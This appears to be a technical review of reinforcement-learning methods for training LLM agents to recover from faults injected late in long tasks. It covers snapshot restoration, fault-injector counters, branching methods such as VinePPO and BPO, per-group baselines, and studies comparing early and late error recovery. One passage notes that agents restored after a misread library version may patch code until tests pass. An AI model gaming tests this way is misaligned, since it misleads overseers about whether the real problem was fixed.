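Their results show why it matters what evidence the agent has already seen. In one experiment, an airline's booking system confirmed a change that it had not made. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those runs, so in most of the 101 they had failed to check rather than ignored evidence. When a fault is placed at a late state, the conversation may already contain evidence that contradicts it. For example, if a server reports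 the wrong version of a package at turn 51, the agent may have read the right one at turn 12.

One snapshot can support several versions of a fault. The package server might recover after two failed requests, stay down while a mirror works, or stay down with no alternative. These versions call for retrying, switching and stopping, respectively, as in Bench2Robust, but they look the same to the agent at first. Practising all three from one state should make it harder for the agent to succeed with a fixed habit, such as always trying a mirror.

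If the task cannot be completed without the package, the version with no alternative needs its own reward, because the final tests would fail whatever the agent did, producing an all-fail group. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues faced the same problem and chose not to reward stopping, since that might have encouraged agents to give up on tasks they could finish. A trainer could instead reward stopping only in continuations where the fault is known to be permanent and the agent reports it accurately.

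Bench2Robust's reward for completed tasks would also need changing, because an agent on a 60-turn task would gain very little by finishing the repair. The reward falls by 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. A success that takes 47 turns or more therefore earns 0.3, and a failed run that completed nearly all the required actions earns almost as much.

### Restoring the injector's counters

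Many faults depend on earlier events, which the program that injects the faults has to track. Suppose the package server is meant to reject two requests and then recover, but it runs outside the sandbox, where all 16 continuations share it. The server rejects the first two requests it receives from any of them and accepts all later ones. At least 14 continuations never encounter the fault, and the trainer may conclude that the agent handles it well.

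If restoring a snapshot instead resets the fault counters to zero, the run can have more faults than the original rules allow. Bench2Robust's injector counts the random faults so far and the consecutive faults on each tool. Suppose a run has used four of its five faults by turn 50, and the last two hit the same tool in a row. In the original run, the next call to that tool cannot have a random fault, and only one more fault can occur anywhere. After the reset, the tool can fail twice more, making four failures in a row, and the run can have nine faults in total. The agent may learn that retrying is useless from a sequence that the original rules would not have allowed.

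The restore also has to preserve the injector's choice of which tool to block. If the injector chooses again at random after each restore, the tool the agent gave up on at turn 20 may now work, while the replacement it has relied on since then is blocked.

The same applies to the random-number generator. If every continuation restores the generator's state, two continuations that make the same calls meet the same faults, so any difference between them comes from the agent's actions. A trainer who wants more variety can give each continuation a different seed and record that seed.

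In the procedure above, the first 50 turns contain no injected faults, so the counters should be at zero when the trainer turns the fault on. Each continuation then needs its own copy of the counters.

### The last turn is not the easiest place for a fault

In an ordinary reverse curriculum, the last turn is the easiest place to start because the least work remains. But after a fault, the agent also needs time to repair the damage.

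Suppose the final tests need a database, and the database stops working. Finding the cause takes two turns, and repairing the database takes three. The limit is 60 turns, but the agent normally finishes its work by turn 52 and spends the remaining turns rechecking it. If the database fails after turn 60, the agent can do nothing. If it fails after turn 58, the agent can find the cause but not repair the database. After turn 55, the agent has exactly the five turns it needs, and after turn 52 it has three to spare.

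Moving the fault earlier than turn 52 does not give the agent more time for the repair. If the fault comes right after turn 40, the agent has 20 turns left but needs 12 of them for its other work, so it still has eight for the repair, and the other 12 add chances for something to go wrong.

A simple model shows the combined effect. Suppose that each of the five diagnosis and repair steps succeeds with probability q, and that the agent can repeat a failed step as long as it has turns left. Each turn of other work has a 2% chance of spoiling the run. With w turns of other work remaining and r turns available for the repair, the agent's chance of success is:

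P(success) = 0.98^w × P(at least 5 successes in r tries, each with probability q)

| Fault after turn | Other work left (w) | Turns for the repair (r) | Success if q = 0.8 | Success if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 54 | 0 | 6 | 66% | 11% |
| 52 | 0 | 8 | 94% | 36% |
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 74% | 29% |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 61% | 23% |

Turn 52 is the easiest position for both agents. If a curriculum began at the last turn, both would always fail. Even turn 55 would be a poor start for the weaker agent, because about 78% of its groups of eight would fail entirely, compared with about 3% at turn 52.

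From this position, the trainer can move the fault earlier, which leaves the agent more work to complete after the repair, or later, which leaves it less time to make the repair. The stronger agent already succeeds more than 90% of the time at turn 52, so it would learn more from faults at turns 54 and 55, or at turn 40 and earlier.

The easiest position for the fault depends on how many turns the agent can spare. If the task needs all 60 turns, no position works, because placing the fault one turn earlier leaves the agent one more turn but also one more turn of work, so it is always five turns short. The trainer then has to choose a fault that is quicker to repair or raise the limit to at least 65, including in the continuations without the fault. If the agent can see the limit, the trainer has to raise it before running the first 50 turns, or the restored conversation will still contain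 the old limit.

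## Learning from several continuations of one state

A trainer that runs 16 continuations from turn 50 gets 16 rewards and needs a rule for turning them into a learning update. GRPO compares attempts at the same task. When the attempts share a state, the trainer can instead compare each reward with the typical reward from that state. This separates good decisions after turn 50 from the luck of reaching turn 50 in a strong position.

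### VinePPO and the value of a state

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used continuations this way for mathematics problems. They estimated the *value* of a state, V(s), which is the model's chance of success from it, by running nine fresh continuations and averaging their rewards. A step's advantage is the change in value that it produces:

A(step) = V(state after the step) − V(state before the step)

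If three of nine continuations from the state before a step succeed, and six of nine from the state after it succeed, the step has an advantage of +0.33. The model trains only on the original solution, and the extra continuations are used only to estimate values.

PPO, the older algorithm that VinePPO modifies, predicts these values with a second neural network. For most of training, that network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO's training rounds took up to five times as long as PPO's, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO's estimates became more accurate toward the end of a solution, where less remained undecided.

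For a long agent task, this would take a lot of compute. Scoring a single 60-turn run with nine continuations from the start of every turn would take 9 × (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 16,470 turns.

### A main run with a few branch points

*Branching Policy Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a cheaper method, BPO, which branches at only a few turns:

1. The agent attempts the task once from the beginning. This is the main run.
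2. The trainer finds the turns where the agent was least certain how to begin its next action, measured by the entropy of its first-token probabilities, and picks the top few as branch points. A minimum spacing keeps them apart.
3. At each branch point, the trainer restores the sandbox and has the agent choose a new action and continue to the end. With the main run's own continuation, this gives K *siblings*, usually four.
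4. Each sibling receives its own reward minus the mean reward of the others, like the right advantage in *Depth Before Breadth*.
5. The trainer passes part of this advantage back to earlier turns, reducing it by 5% per turn. A turn ten turns before the branch point receives about 60% of it.

If Gₖ is the reward of sibling k, its advantage is

Aₖ = Gₖ − (sum of the other siblings' rewards) / (K − 1)

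If one of four siblings succeeds, it has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −0.33. If two succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.67 and each failure has −0.67.

The formulas cover the action at the branch point and the turns before it, but do not specify how to credit the later turns of a continuation. This matters for faults because a repair usually takes several turns. *TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) applies the result of the sibling comparison to every turn up to the next branch point, which would also work for repairs.

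### Why siblings give a less noisy signal

The law of total variance divides the variance of the reward R into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s)] + Var(E[R | s])

The first part is how much results vary among continuations of the same state s, averaged over states. The second is how much the success rate differs between states.

Suppose half of all runs reach turn 50 with the right diagnosis of a bug and go on to succeed 90% of the time. The other half have the wrong diagnosis and succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Among runs continued from either state, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from the difference between the states, whose success rates are each 0.4 from the average (0.4² = 0.16).

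The mean of the other rewards is an estimate, so subtracting it multiplies the variance by K / (K − 1). With four independent attempts from turn 1, the variance of the advantage is 0.25 × 4/3, or about 0.33. With four siblings from turn 50, it is 0.09 × 4/3 = 0.12, which is 64% lower. In general, the reduction is K / (K − 1) times the variance of V(s). The proof uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

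When an agent succeeds after the right diagnosis, its advantage averages +0.5 against attempts from turn 1, but only +0.1 against its siblings (other continuations of the same state), because the agent usually succeeds from there. When it recovers from the wrong diagnosis, its advantage against siblings averages +0.9.

According to a corollary in the paper, later branch points give lower-variance estimates because more of the outcome has been settled. Suppose that by turn 55, 80% of the runs with the right diagnosis are certain to succeed, 80% of those with the wrong diagnosis are certain to fail, and the rest in both groups have an even chance of success. The average variance from a single state is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, down from 0.09 at turn 50.

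But much of that reduction comes from states where there is nothing left to learn. In four out of five of these turn-55 states, all siblings get the same result, so every advantage is zero. At turn 50, four siblings all get the same result about 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four attempts from turn 1. The corollary therefore doesn't show that practice from later states is more useful. To get a useful signal, a trainer needs late states where the outcome is still undecided, which a fault can create.

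### Results and matched compute

The BPO team trained Qwen2.5-7B on three kinds of task and Llama 3.1 8B on one, with three training runs per setting. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Method | WebShop, Qwen | ALFWorld, Qwen | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | WebShop, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 | 61.0 |
| BPO | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 65.2 |

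BPO matched GRPO's final performance after about 1,840 updates instead of 3,000. The variance of its gradient norm, a measure of how much the size of the updates fluctuates, was 42% of GRPO's early in training and 58% near the end. The comparison with VinePPO is less informative because the BPO team gave VinePPO only eight value continuations per task, while Kazemnejad and colleagues, who introduced the method, ran nine from every step.

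On SWE-bench Verified, the share of training steps with a usable signal (at least one advantage above 0.1 in absolute value) rose from 71% with GRPO to 94% with BPO. Continuations from the same branch point often have the same outcome, but BPO has several branch points per task, and mixed outcomes at one of them are enough to provide a signal.

The paper describes its comparison of GRPO and BPO as matched in the number of rewards per task, but it gives two accounts of how they were matched. GRPO used eight attempts per task. In one account, BPO used four branch points with four siblings each, which gives 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 rewards, "sub-sampled" to match GRPO. In the other, BPO used two branch points, which gives seven rewards. The WebShop score of 67.8% also appears in an ablation with about 13 rewards per task, so the main result may come from that setting.

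Extra rewards explain little of the gain on WebShop, because the unbranched method scored only 62.4% with 13 attempts. The team reports no such check for the other two tasks. Continuations also take less computation than full attempts because they are shorter. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a continuation from a branch point chosen uniformly at random takes about half as much. By that estimate, BPO's 13 rewards require about as much computation as seven full attempts, slightly less than GRPO's eight. They would require more if the uncertain turns tend to come early.

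### Where to branch, and what snapshots cost

The choice of branch points made a large difference on WebShop:

| Branch points | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Where the agent was most certain | 60.8 |
| Random | 64.5 |
| Equally spaced | 65.2 |
| Where the agent was least certain | 67.8 |
| Where a separate value network saw the largest differences | 68.4 |

Where the agent is certain, sibling continuations tend to repeat the same action, so comparing them provides little information. Random branch points still beat the unbranched method by about two points. When training targets a particular late fault, the fault largely determines the branch point, so the gain may be closer to that of random or equally spaced points, unless the fault itself makes the agent uncertain.

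With the total number of siblings roughly fixed, two per branch point gave 64.8%, four gave 67.8% and eight gave 67.9%. The paper's theory favours two siblings at as many branch points as possible, but four or eight did better in the experiments.

The reported snapshot overhead is 0.6% of rollout time on WebShop, 2.4% on ALFWorld and 4.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where each snapshot takes 1.92 seconds. Four snapshots per rollout would account for the SWE-bench figure, but the snapshot times in the paper would then give 1.5% on WebShop and 6.1% on ALFWorld. The most uncertain turns are known only after the main run ends, so the trainer must have taken a snapshot at every turn or be able to replay the commands. Taking snapshots at all 25 turns of a SWE-bench run would take 48 seconds, about 26% of the average rollout. With a faster system such as DeltaBox, this overhead would be negligible.

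### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a faithful snapshot. Suppose the snapshot leaves out a running database. The main run still has the database, so its continuation succeeds, while the continuations restored from the snapshot fail. Training then reinforces the main run's actions even if they were no better than the others.

The proof also assumes that the current agent produced the prefix. If a person or an older model produced it, the siblings still show which actions work best from that state. But the agent may rarely reach that state, so improving there may not improve its performance from turn 1.

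Finally, the proof assumes that all siblings are independent draws from the same state. The main run's continuation does not quite meet this condition, because the trainer chooses the branch points based on the whole run. For example, turn 50 becomes a branch point only if the turns after it were less uncertain, and those turns depend on what the agent did at turn 50.

*SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a related method for search agents, which branches where the agent wrote improbable text. On average, the original continuation's advantage was 0.076 lower than a fresh continuation's, while two fresh continuations differed by only 0.001. BPO uses the agent's uncertainty before it acts, so its bias is probably smaller.

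The same problem arises when a trainer places a fault. In the procedure for late faults, the trainer picks turn 50 because the agent requested a package at turn 51 of the recorded run. The agent may never request that package in fresh continuations. The simplest solution is to leave out the recorded continuation and compare only fresh ones.

### Earlier turns receive no information on average

BPO passes the sibling advantages back to the turns before the branch point, but this cannot tell those turns whether they were good. If S is the sum of the K rewards, the sibling advantages add up to

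S − (K × S − S) / (K − 1) = 0

All siblings share the earlier turns. If the trainer gives those turns the average of the siblings' advantages, that average is always zero. If it gives them only the main run's advantage, they receive zero on average from any given state, as stated in the paper's variance proof.

In the example, the siblings succeed 90% of the time from the state that follows a right diagnosis at turn 10, and 10% of the time from the state that follows a wrong one. Their advantages average zero in both cases, so the sibling baseline has removed the 0.16 of variance that came from the difference between the states. That difference is noise when judging the actions after turn 50, but it is the only information the reward provides about turns 1 to 49. The paper's claim that BPO estimates the full policy gradient without bias is therefore too strong. The proof covers only the decisions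 at branch points.

Yet removing the passed-back credit lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points. The paper omits the detailed results, so the reason is unclear. The biased choice of branch points could leave some information in the main run's advantage, or the code could differ from the formula. The passed-back terms also change the size of the updates. Chance may also contribute, since BPO's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.9 points across training runs.

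To credit earlier turns, a trainer has to compare different prefixes. VinePPO compares the values before and after each step. If the task starts with a 50% success rate and the right diagnosis raises it to 90%, that step receives a credit of +0.4. The left advantage in *Depth Before Breadth* also compares states reached by different openings, and SPROUT trains on full attempts as well as branches. Zou and colleagues start several full runs, branch from each, and score a turn by the results of all the continuations that follow it, relative to all attempts at the task. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines comparisons within and between trees, partly because a single tree has too few attempts for a reliable average.

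TSBPO also compares actions taken after the same observation in different attempts. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 81.1% of tasks with this comparison and 75.9% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Earlier turns can matter even when the trainer causes the fault. An agent that stored local copies of its packages at turn 12 can keep working when the package server fails at turn 51. Continuations from one later snapshot all share turn 12, so comparing them cannot teach the agent to make those copies.

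### Separate baselines for faulted and clean continuations

Suppose that from one snapshot, seven of eight clean continuations succeed and three of eight faulted ones do. The trainer can subtract the mean of all the other continuations, or only the mean of those in the same group:

| Continuation | Number | Advantage with one baseline | Advantage with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulted, succeeds | 3 | +0.40 | +0.71 |
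| Faulted, fails | 5 | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| Clean, succeeds | 7 | +0.40 | +0.14 |
| Clean, fails | 1 | −0.67 | −1.00 |

If faulted and clean continuations share one baseline, a successful repair gets no more advantage than a success without a fault. The faulted continuations have an average advantage of −0.27 and the clean ones +0.27, even though the trainer, not the agent, chose which ones would have the fault. Using a separate baseline for each group, as NoisyAgent also does, removes this difference.

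*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proves that a baseline can depend on an outside disturbance without biasing training, as long as the disturbance is independent of the agent's actions. In one experiment, an agent assigned incoming jobs to two servers, and a burst of large jobs could make a good decision look bad. When the baseline took the actual sequence of jobs into account, the variance of the gradient was 50 times lower and the final reward was 33% higher.

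A single baseline isn't biased on average here either, because the trainer assigns the fault independently of the agent's actions. It mainly adds noise, which matters with only 16 continuations.

The trainer should group continuations by whether the fault was switched on, not by whether the agent encountered it. Suppose four of eight faulted continuations avoid the package server and all succeed, while the other four contact it and only one succeeds. With one baseline for all eight, each continuation that avoids the server gets an advantage of +0.43. With a separate baseline for the four that avoid it, each gets zero, so the agent receives no credit for avoiding the server. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the general form of this trade-off. Scoring within groups removes the offset between them, but it trains the agent to do better within each group rather than to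 move to a better one.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also shift weight toward the clean group. The standard deviation is 0.33 in the clean group and 0.48 in the faulted group, so the division would enlarge the clean advantages about 1.5 times as much. BPO's formula avoids this because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

### What the gap between the groups measures

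The clean group succeeds 88% of the time and the faulted group 38%. The gap of 50 percentage points estimates how much the fault lowers the current agent's chance of success from this state. It does not score any particular action, so it should not be included in the advantages. Chen and colleagues use a similar gap in NoisyAgent to decide when to make the noise harder.

Continuations with and without the fault both have to start from the restored snapshot. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether one model can correct another's mistake. They restore the state before the mistake, replace one action and let the original agent continue five times. They then repeat this with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the replacement. When they checked 143 recorded runs with placebos, 40 failed to repeat their original result in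 at least four of five restarts. If a trainer compared faulted continuations with the recorded run alone, some of the apparent damage would therefore be due to chance or the restart.

Differences between individual runs are just as unreliable. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So when a faulted continuation ends differently from a clean one, the fault may have had no effect.

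With eight continuations per group, the standard error of the 50-point gap is about 21 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 35 continuations per group. The gap also depends on both how often the agent encounters the fault and how well it handles it. If half of the faulted continuations never contact the server, a 50-point gap could mean that the agent fails in nearly all of the continuations that do.

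## Whether late faults teach more than early ones

A fault that ruins many runs isn't necessarily worth practising. In the database example, a fault after turn 58 made every run fail, but the agent could have learned nothing from practising it.

There are therefore three separate questions: whether late faults do more damage, whether they are harder to recover from, and whether training on them improves an agent more for the same compute. Most of the published evidence concerns damage and recovery, and it is mixed.

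### Errors in the last step

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage errors do by inserting a single error into correct solutions of GSM8K arithmetic problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then continued the solution from the error. Numeric errors changed a number, and symbolic errors swapped an operator for its opposite, such as plus for minus.

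| Type of error | Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 4 | 2 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 14.6 |
| Numeric | 4 | 3 | 95.8 | 66.2 | 29.6 |
| Numeric | 4 | 4 | 95.8 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Symbolic | 2 | 2 | 98.9 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 2 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 17.9 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 3 | 96.2 | 39.4 | 56.8 |

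Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model becomes committed to its reasoning as it goes on and stops correcting itself. A simpler explanation is that a later error leaves fewer steps to detect it, and an error in the last step leaves none. The results for symbolic errors fit this explanation. An error in step 2 lowered the score by 44 points when it was the last step, but by only 18 when another step followed.

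The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper's appendix gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean position hardly mattered.

The experiment can't show that late errors are better training material. Zhang and colleagues use their result to check late steps more strictly. A Llama 3.1 model reached 86.9% accuracy with this method, compared with 84.3% when every step had equal weight. The model trains on corrected solutions, so it never practises recovering from an error.

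In longer tool-use tasks, faults may do the most damage in the middle. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise early, midway or late in runs by four families of models, and noise in the middle hurt most models more than noise at either end. The suggested reason is that agents are cautious early and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they rely heavily on the information they have already gathered.

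The type of fault can easily hide the effect of timing. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between fault-free runs. It occurred at a median of step 5, while a timeout occurred at a median of step 2. But a renamed parameter also occurred at a median of step 5 and did not clearly reduce recovery, so timing alone can't explain the difference.

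### Recovering early and recovering late

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, argue that early recovery matters most. They define an agent's regret as its extra loss compared with the best recovery behaviour, and predict it from an efficiency score (ES), which is the success rate reduced to account for token cost:

regret ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount that makes later losses count for less. For their best system, ES was 0.814 and γ was 0.9, which predicts a regret of 1.86. They measured 1.87 relative to the best recovery method they tested.

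Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also tracked a recovery score over six steps. A baseline without a recovery method scored 34.8 at step 1, 12.7 at step 3 and 0 at step 6. Their best system scored 78.3, 84.0 and 59.5 at the same steps. They conclude that good early recovery prevents later errors from building up.

Part of this conclusion comes from the discount. With γ at 0.9, a failure at turn 50 counts for less than 1% as much as the same failure at turn 5. This discounting doesn't apply to a coding task with one reward at the end, where a fault that breaks the final tests loses the whole reward whenever it occurs.

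The scores also compare different systems, and a system that recovers well at step 1 may be better at everything. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have had to move the same fault to different steps for the same agent. Since every system scored lower at step 6 than at step 1, the results could equally mean that late recovery is harder and needs more practice.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared early and late recovery more directly in *AndroidFlux*. They found the first mistake in each of 312 runs by agents operating Android phones, restored the phone to a point near the mistake, and had other agents continue.

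They compared two remedies. The first, rewinding, returned the agent to just before the mistake. Its benefit is the difference in success between starting there and starting just after the mistake. The second left the mistake in place but supplied the agent's next action. Its benefit is the difference in success between supplying an action from a successful recovery and supplying one from a failed recovery.

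| Steps before the mistake | Cases | Benefit of rewinding (points) | Benefit of a good next action (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

Rewinding helped most after early mistakes, while supplying a good next action helped more after later ones. Between the first and last rows, the advantage of the supplied action over rewinding grew by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8). The advantage also grew for 17 of 18 models, and for short, medium and long tasks.

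Lim and colleagues suggest that a second attempt takes little work early on, while an agent with a long history needs the right action more than another chance to think. Rewinding helps only a little late in a run, possibly because the agent makes the same mistake again, so the small benefit doesn't prove that late mistakes do little damage.

For training, the results of supplying actions are more informative than those of rewinding. Reinforcement learning can only teach an agent to choose between actions if the choice affects the reward. After the earliest mistakes, the next action made almost no difference, perhaps because the agent had time to find a better one later. After later mistakes, it changed the result by about 6 to 8 points. This is some evidence for later practice, but "late" here means seven or more steps in, far from turn 50. A difference of 6 points is also far too small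 to detect with eight continuations of each kind.

### Where an agent's own mistakes begin

If most failures begin early, training that starts at turn 50 may address their consequences rather than their causes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of failure in 95 runs by multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which people have labelled the decisive mistake. In those 88, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run's length.

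The delay is long partly because Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step where the agent gives its wrong final answer, or where the run ends. An AI model also labelled the runs, and no person has checked a sample of its labels. In the 88 Who&When runs, the step it labelled as the origin was within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake 59% of the time, and earlier than the human label in 37 runs.

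*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed command-line runs, with two people reviewing every label. The median run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign appeared around step 16. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover afterwards, so another attempt from the same state might have recovered.

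The medians from Who&When, scaled to a 60-turn task, would put the original error at about turn 11 and the symptom at about turn 51. Suppose the agent misreads which version of a library the project needs at turn 11, and the tests fail at turn 51. If a trainer restores turn 50, every continuation starts with the same misreading. Some continuations may patch the code until the tests pass, and training would reinforce those patches, but none would practise reading the version correctly at turn 11.

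Late practice could still teach the agent to look for the cause. In 72% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent continuing from turn 50 could earn its reward by reopening the project file and correcting the version, if it has enough turns left to redo the affected work.

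*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested this kind of training on computer-use agents. Agents trained on recoveries from errors further back in the workflow recovered in 10.33% of test cases, compared with 0.35% for agents trained on the same number of tokens from clean successes. They also did better on tasks from a clean start, at 24.45% compared with 13.77%. Recovery rose to 12.96% in a variant that left out checks on how the training tasks were built, because the agent redid earlier work indiscriminately. That helped when every test case contained an error, but success from a clean start fell by 7.24 points.

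The objection about symptoms doesn't apply to a fault that the trainer switches on at turn 51 of a healthy run, because the cause is then inside the continuation. But most of the failures in these studies are of a different kind. Zhao and colleagues attribute only 8.8% of decisive errors to obstacles in the environment, and most of the rest to false assumptions, ignored requirements or missing knowledge. Both studies probably undercount environment faults, because the tasks ran in sandboxes. Zhao and colleagues also had no usable record of 1,197 runs that ended abnormally, mainly for infrastructure reasons, which probably adds to their undercount.

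Some failures seem to begin late in a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, and measured how closely each followed the usual sequence of tool calls. The two groups were indistinguishable for the first half of the run. After that, each unusual call made the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. This suggests that some failed runs were still recoverable halfway through, but it doesn't rule out an early cause, because an agent can misread a file at turn 11 and still make the usual tool calls for many turns.

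### A late fault needs an open outcome

The amount an agent can learn from a state depends on how undecided the outcome is. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and earns a reward R of 1 or 0. The average reward is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared reward is also p, so the variance is

Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

In a simple case, the same expression gives the size of the learning signal. Suppose the package server is down and the agent either tries a mirror, which always works, or keeps retrying, which always fails. It tries the mirror with probability p. If θ is the strength of its preference for the mirror, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), then a small increase in θ raises the success rate by

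dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

for each unit of θ. The average update is proportional to this slope when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which turns the average update into √(p(1 − p)) for large groups.

| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | Groups of eight with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
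| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 8% |

An agent that reaches turn 50 in good order may have a 99% chance of success, so its outcomes rarely vary and ordinary practice from there teaches it very little. A fault that lowers the chance to 50% makes the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, about 25 times as large. A fault that lowers it to 1% does more damage but leaves the variance unchanged, because the outcome is as predictable as it was at 99%.

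The outcome of a run is often already decided by its late states. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, half of the failed runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, so most of their late states probably offer little chance of success, while late states from successful runs offer little chance of failure. The lower variance of late branch points therefore does not prove that they are useful for practice.

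An open outcome isn't enough either. If the server comes back by itself half the time and nothing else works, then p is 0.5, but the agent's choice makes no difference. More generally, if the agent chooses the mirror with probability q, and succeeds with probability a after choosing it and b otherwise, the slope is

q(1 − q)(a − b)

This is zero when a and b are equal, however much the rewards vary. A trainer must therefore look for states where different responses lead to different results. Better error messages may help. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) runs a group of recovery attempts from one failed tool call and reports that explicit feedback about the failure usually makes their outcomes vary more.

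### The cost of practice and the number of runs it helps

A continuation also takes fewer turns to generate when the fault comes late. If 16 continuations of a 60-turn task start from the same snapshot, each takes 50.6 turns when the fault comes after turn 10 and 13.1 when it comes after turn 50, including its share of the turns before the snapshot.

| Fault after turn | Success rate p | p(1 − p) | Turns per continuation | p(1 − p) per 1,000 turns |
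|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50.6 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 13.1 | 0.8 |

By this measure, a late fault teaches more than an early fault with a 50% success rate, as long as the agent's success rate after the late fault is between about 7% and 93%. Outside that range, the outcome is too predictable for the saving in turns to make up for it.

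The reward after a late fault also depends more on whether the repair worked. Suppose the repair takes five turns, a failed repair always ruins the run, and every later turn has a 2% chance of ruining it. An agent that repairs the early fault has 45 turns left and succeeds 40% of the time, while one that repairs the late fault has five turns left and succeeds 90% of the time. This makes a − b more than twice as large for the late fault. The early continuation is still useful, though, because it also gives the agent 45 turns of practice at the rest of the task.

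How much training on late faults helps an agent in use depends on how many real runs reach turn 50. If 2% of the remaining runs end at each turn and the server is equally likely to fail at any turn, about 26% of the faults in a 60-turn task come in the first ten turns and only 9% in the last ten. A skill that works only in those last ten turns would seldom be useful, and it would never be used in tasks of 50 turns or fewer.

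Late faults put more finished work at risk. Under the same assumptions, faults in the last ten turns endanger more than four times as much work in total as faults in the first ten, measured by the turns completed before each fault. An operator who can easily restart runs that fail early may therefore care most about the rarer late faults.

### Early, late or mixed practice

No published study appears to have trained the same agent on early faults only, late faults only and a mixture, using equal compute. The closest comparison is in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to operate a computer. It kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the limit on the number of steps from the error to the end of the task in the recovery examples.

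| Longest recovery in the training data | Success after an error (%) | Success on ordinary OSWorld computer tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| 2 steps | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 steps | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| 7 steps | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| No limit | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Training on examples with at most two steps left gave about a third of the full improvement after errors, and including examples with up to five steps left gave most of it. Practising only at the very end was therefore clearly worse than covering a wider range, but the longest recoveries added little. No version used only long recoveries, so the results don't show how well practising only on early errors would have worked. An error with two steps left may also come at step 3 of a short task or step 50 of a long one, so the number of steps left doesn't measure how many steps came before the error.

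Lim and colleagues ran another partial comparison, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,400 examples in each version. Training only on states just after a mistake raised recovery from 21.5% to 30.8% but lowered success from a clean start from 20.0% to 18.5%. Mixing ordinary examples with states just before and just after mistakes gave 26.2% recovery and 27.7% success from a clean start. The percentages match a test of 65 cases, which would mean that training only on post-mistake states gained six recoveries and lost one clean success. One lost success is weak evidence that the model became too specialized, though the mixture's gain of five clean successes is somewhat more convincing. The experiment compared sources of data and did not separate early mistakes from late ones.

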